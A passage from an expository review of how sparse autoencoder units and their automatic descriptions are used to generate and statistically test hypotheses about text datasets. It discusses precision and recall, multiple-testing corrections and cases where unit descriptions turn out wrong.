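Precision is the share of texts matching the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that match the description. Suppose that 80 per cent of the texts that activate the unit are positive, against 50 per cent of the others, and that the unit and the concept each occur in 5 per cent of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so the share of positive texts must be at least 19 percentage points higher among texts that match the description than among those that don't. If both are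 0.7, δ exceeds the original difference of 0.30, so no difference is guaranteed.

They therefore tested the descriptions themselves on held-out texts. They used a language model to judge whether each text matched each description, then ran a regression on all 20 descriptions per dataset together to see which ones predicted the label. Across restaurant reviews, headlines and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods.

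Headlines that put a question to the reader got fewer clicks, contrary to what their writers would expect. Each reader was randomly shown one of two headlines for the same article, so the article's subject can't explain the difference. In the speeches, earlier research had found that the phrase "oil companies" predicts a Democratic speaker. The corresponding hypothesis was that criticism of oil companies predicts one, which adds context that the phrase lacks. A larger run on the speeches produced 33 significant hypotheses, 28 of which remained predictive after accounting for 300 known partisan phrases.

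The patterns could still be dataset artifacts, except in the randomized headlines. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a likely example from a comparison of replies by different language models. One hypothesis was that one model's replies contain corrupted characters, which could easily come from how someone saved the replies.

Later methods select the units differently. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for variables that the researcher specifies, such as product category. This would help with a word like "minutes", whose sign differs between car and pet products. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) first keeps the units whose average activation differs most between the classes, then ranks them by the size of their weights. The first step would exclude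 a pure suppressor such as "policy", which is equally common in both classes.

### More units than texts

An autoencoder can have from a few thousand to a million units, so searching through them turns up chance associations, just as searching through a large vocabulary does. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 units, of which 100 really differ between two groups. Even if a test at the 5 per cent level finds all 100, it will also flag about 495 of the other 9,900. About 83 per cent of the apparent discoveries would then be false.

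Carlson reanalysed a survey experiment on inflation. Some participants read an explanation that blamed pent-up consumer demand, and the next day all participants explained inflation in their own words. The analysis tested 5,420 units across 758 answers. A Bonferroni correction left 97 significant units. Carlson's preferred procedure, which limits the probability of five or more false discoveries to 5 per cent, found 162. Like a permutation test, it accounts for how the units vary together.

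The results included the expected units for consumer demand, but also units for greed and for Joe Biden taking office, which the original researchers' hand-made categories had missed. Many of the 162 units had nearly the same description, so they represent fewer than 162 separate findings. In a second experiment, with 673 answers and 5,548 units, a procedure that limits the chance of even one false discovery found only three units, one of which responded to "a" or "an" before the word "result". Allowing up to four false discoveries raised the total to 17, but didn't show which were false.

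Carlson suggests checking the procedure by randomly assigning participants to imaginary groups, which effectively shuffles the labels. If the procedure still produces many discoveries, it is too lenient.

### When a unit's description is wrong

A unit that passes these tests may still have the wrong description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An analyst who saw only the description would have mistaken a sensible unit for an artifact. Carlson warns that ready-made descriptions often fit new data poorly because they come from other texts, and recommends writing new ones from the texts under study.

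Strong and weak activations of the same unit can also differ in meaning. In the news classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues found a unit whose strongest activations all came from text about the Space Shuttle. The texts that activated it more weakly included a sentence in which someone "shuttled" between places and another about the USS Enterprise. A description based on the strongest examples would therefore be misleading for many of the texts that activate the unit.

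Some errors in a unit's description can't show up in a test on the same kind of data. Dugan and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score, but it will fail on texts where "Tom" follows other words. In an informal check, they had language models turn descriptions into exact search patterns. About half of the descriptions matched their units almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

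Accuracy can also be a misleading score for descriptions of rarely active units. Carlson accepts a description if it correctly predicts whether the unit is active for more than 75 per cent of held-out texts. If a unit is active in 5 per cent of texts, a description that matched no texts would still be right 95 per cent of the time. Movva and colleagues use precision and recall, and this description would have a recall of zero.

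Dugan and colleagues also checked their descriptions by having a language model rewrite each text to remove only what a description mentioned. They compared the resulting change in the detector's output with the effect of switching off the unit directly. For peer reviews, the two changes went in the same direction for 89 to 99 per cent of units, depending on the version of the detector, but for the broader collection the figure was only 60 to 81 per cent.
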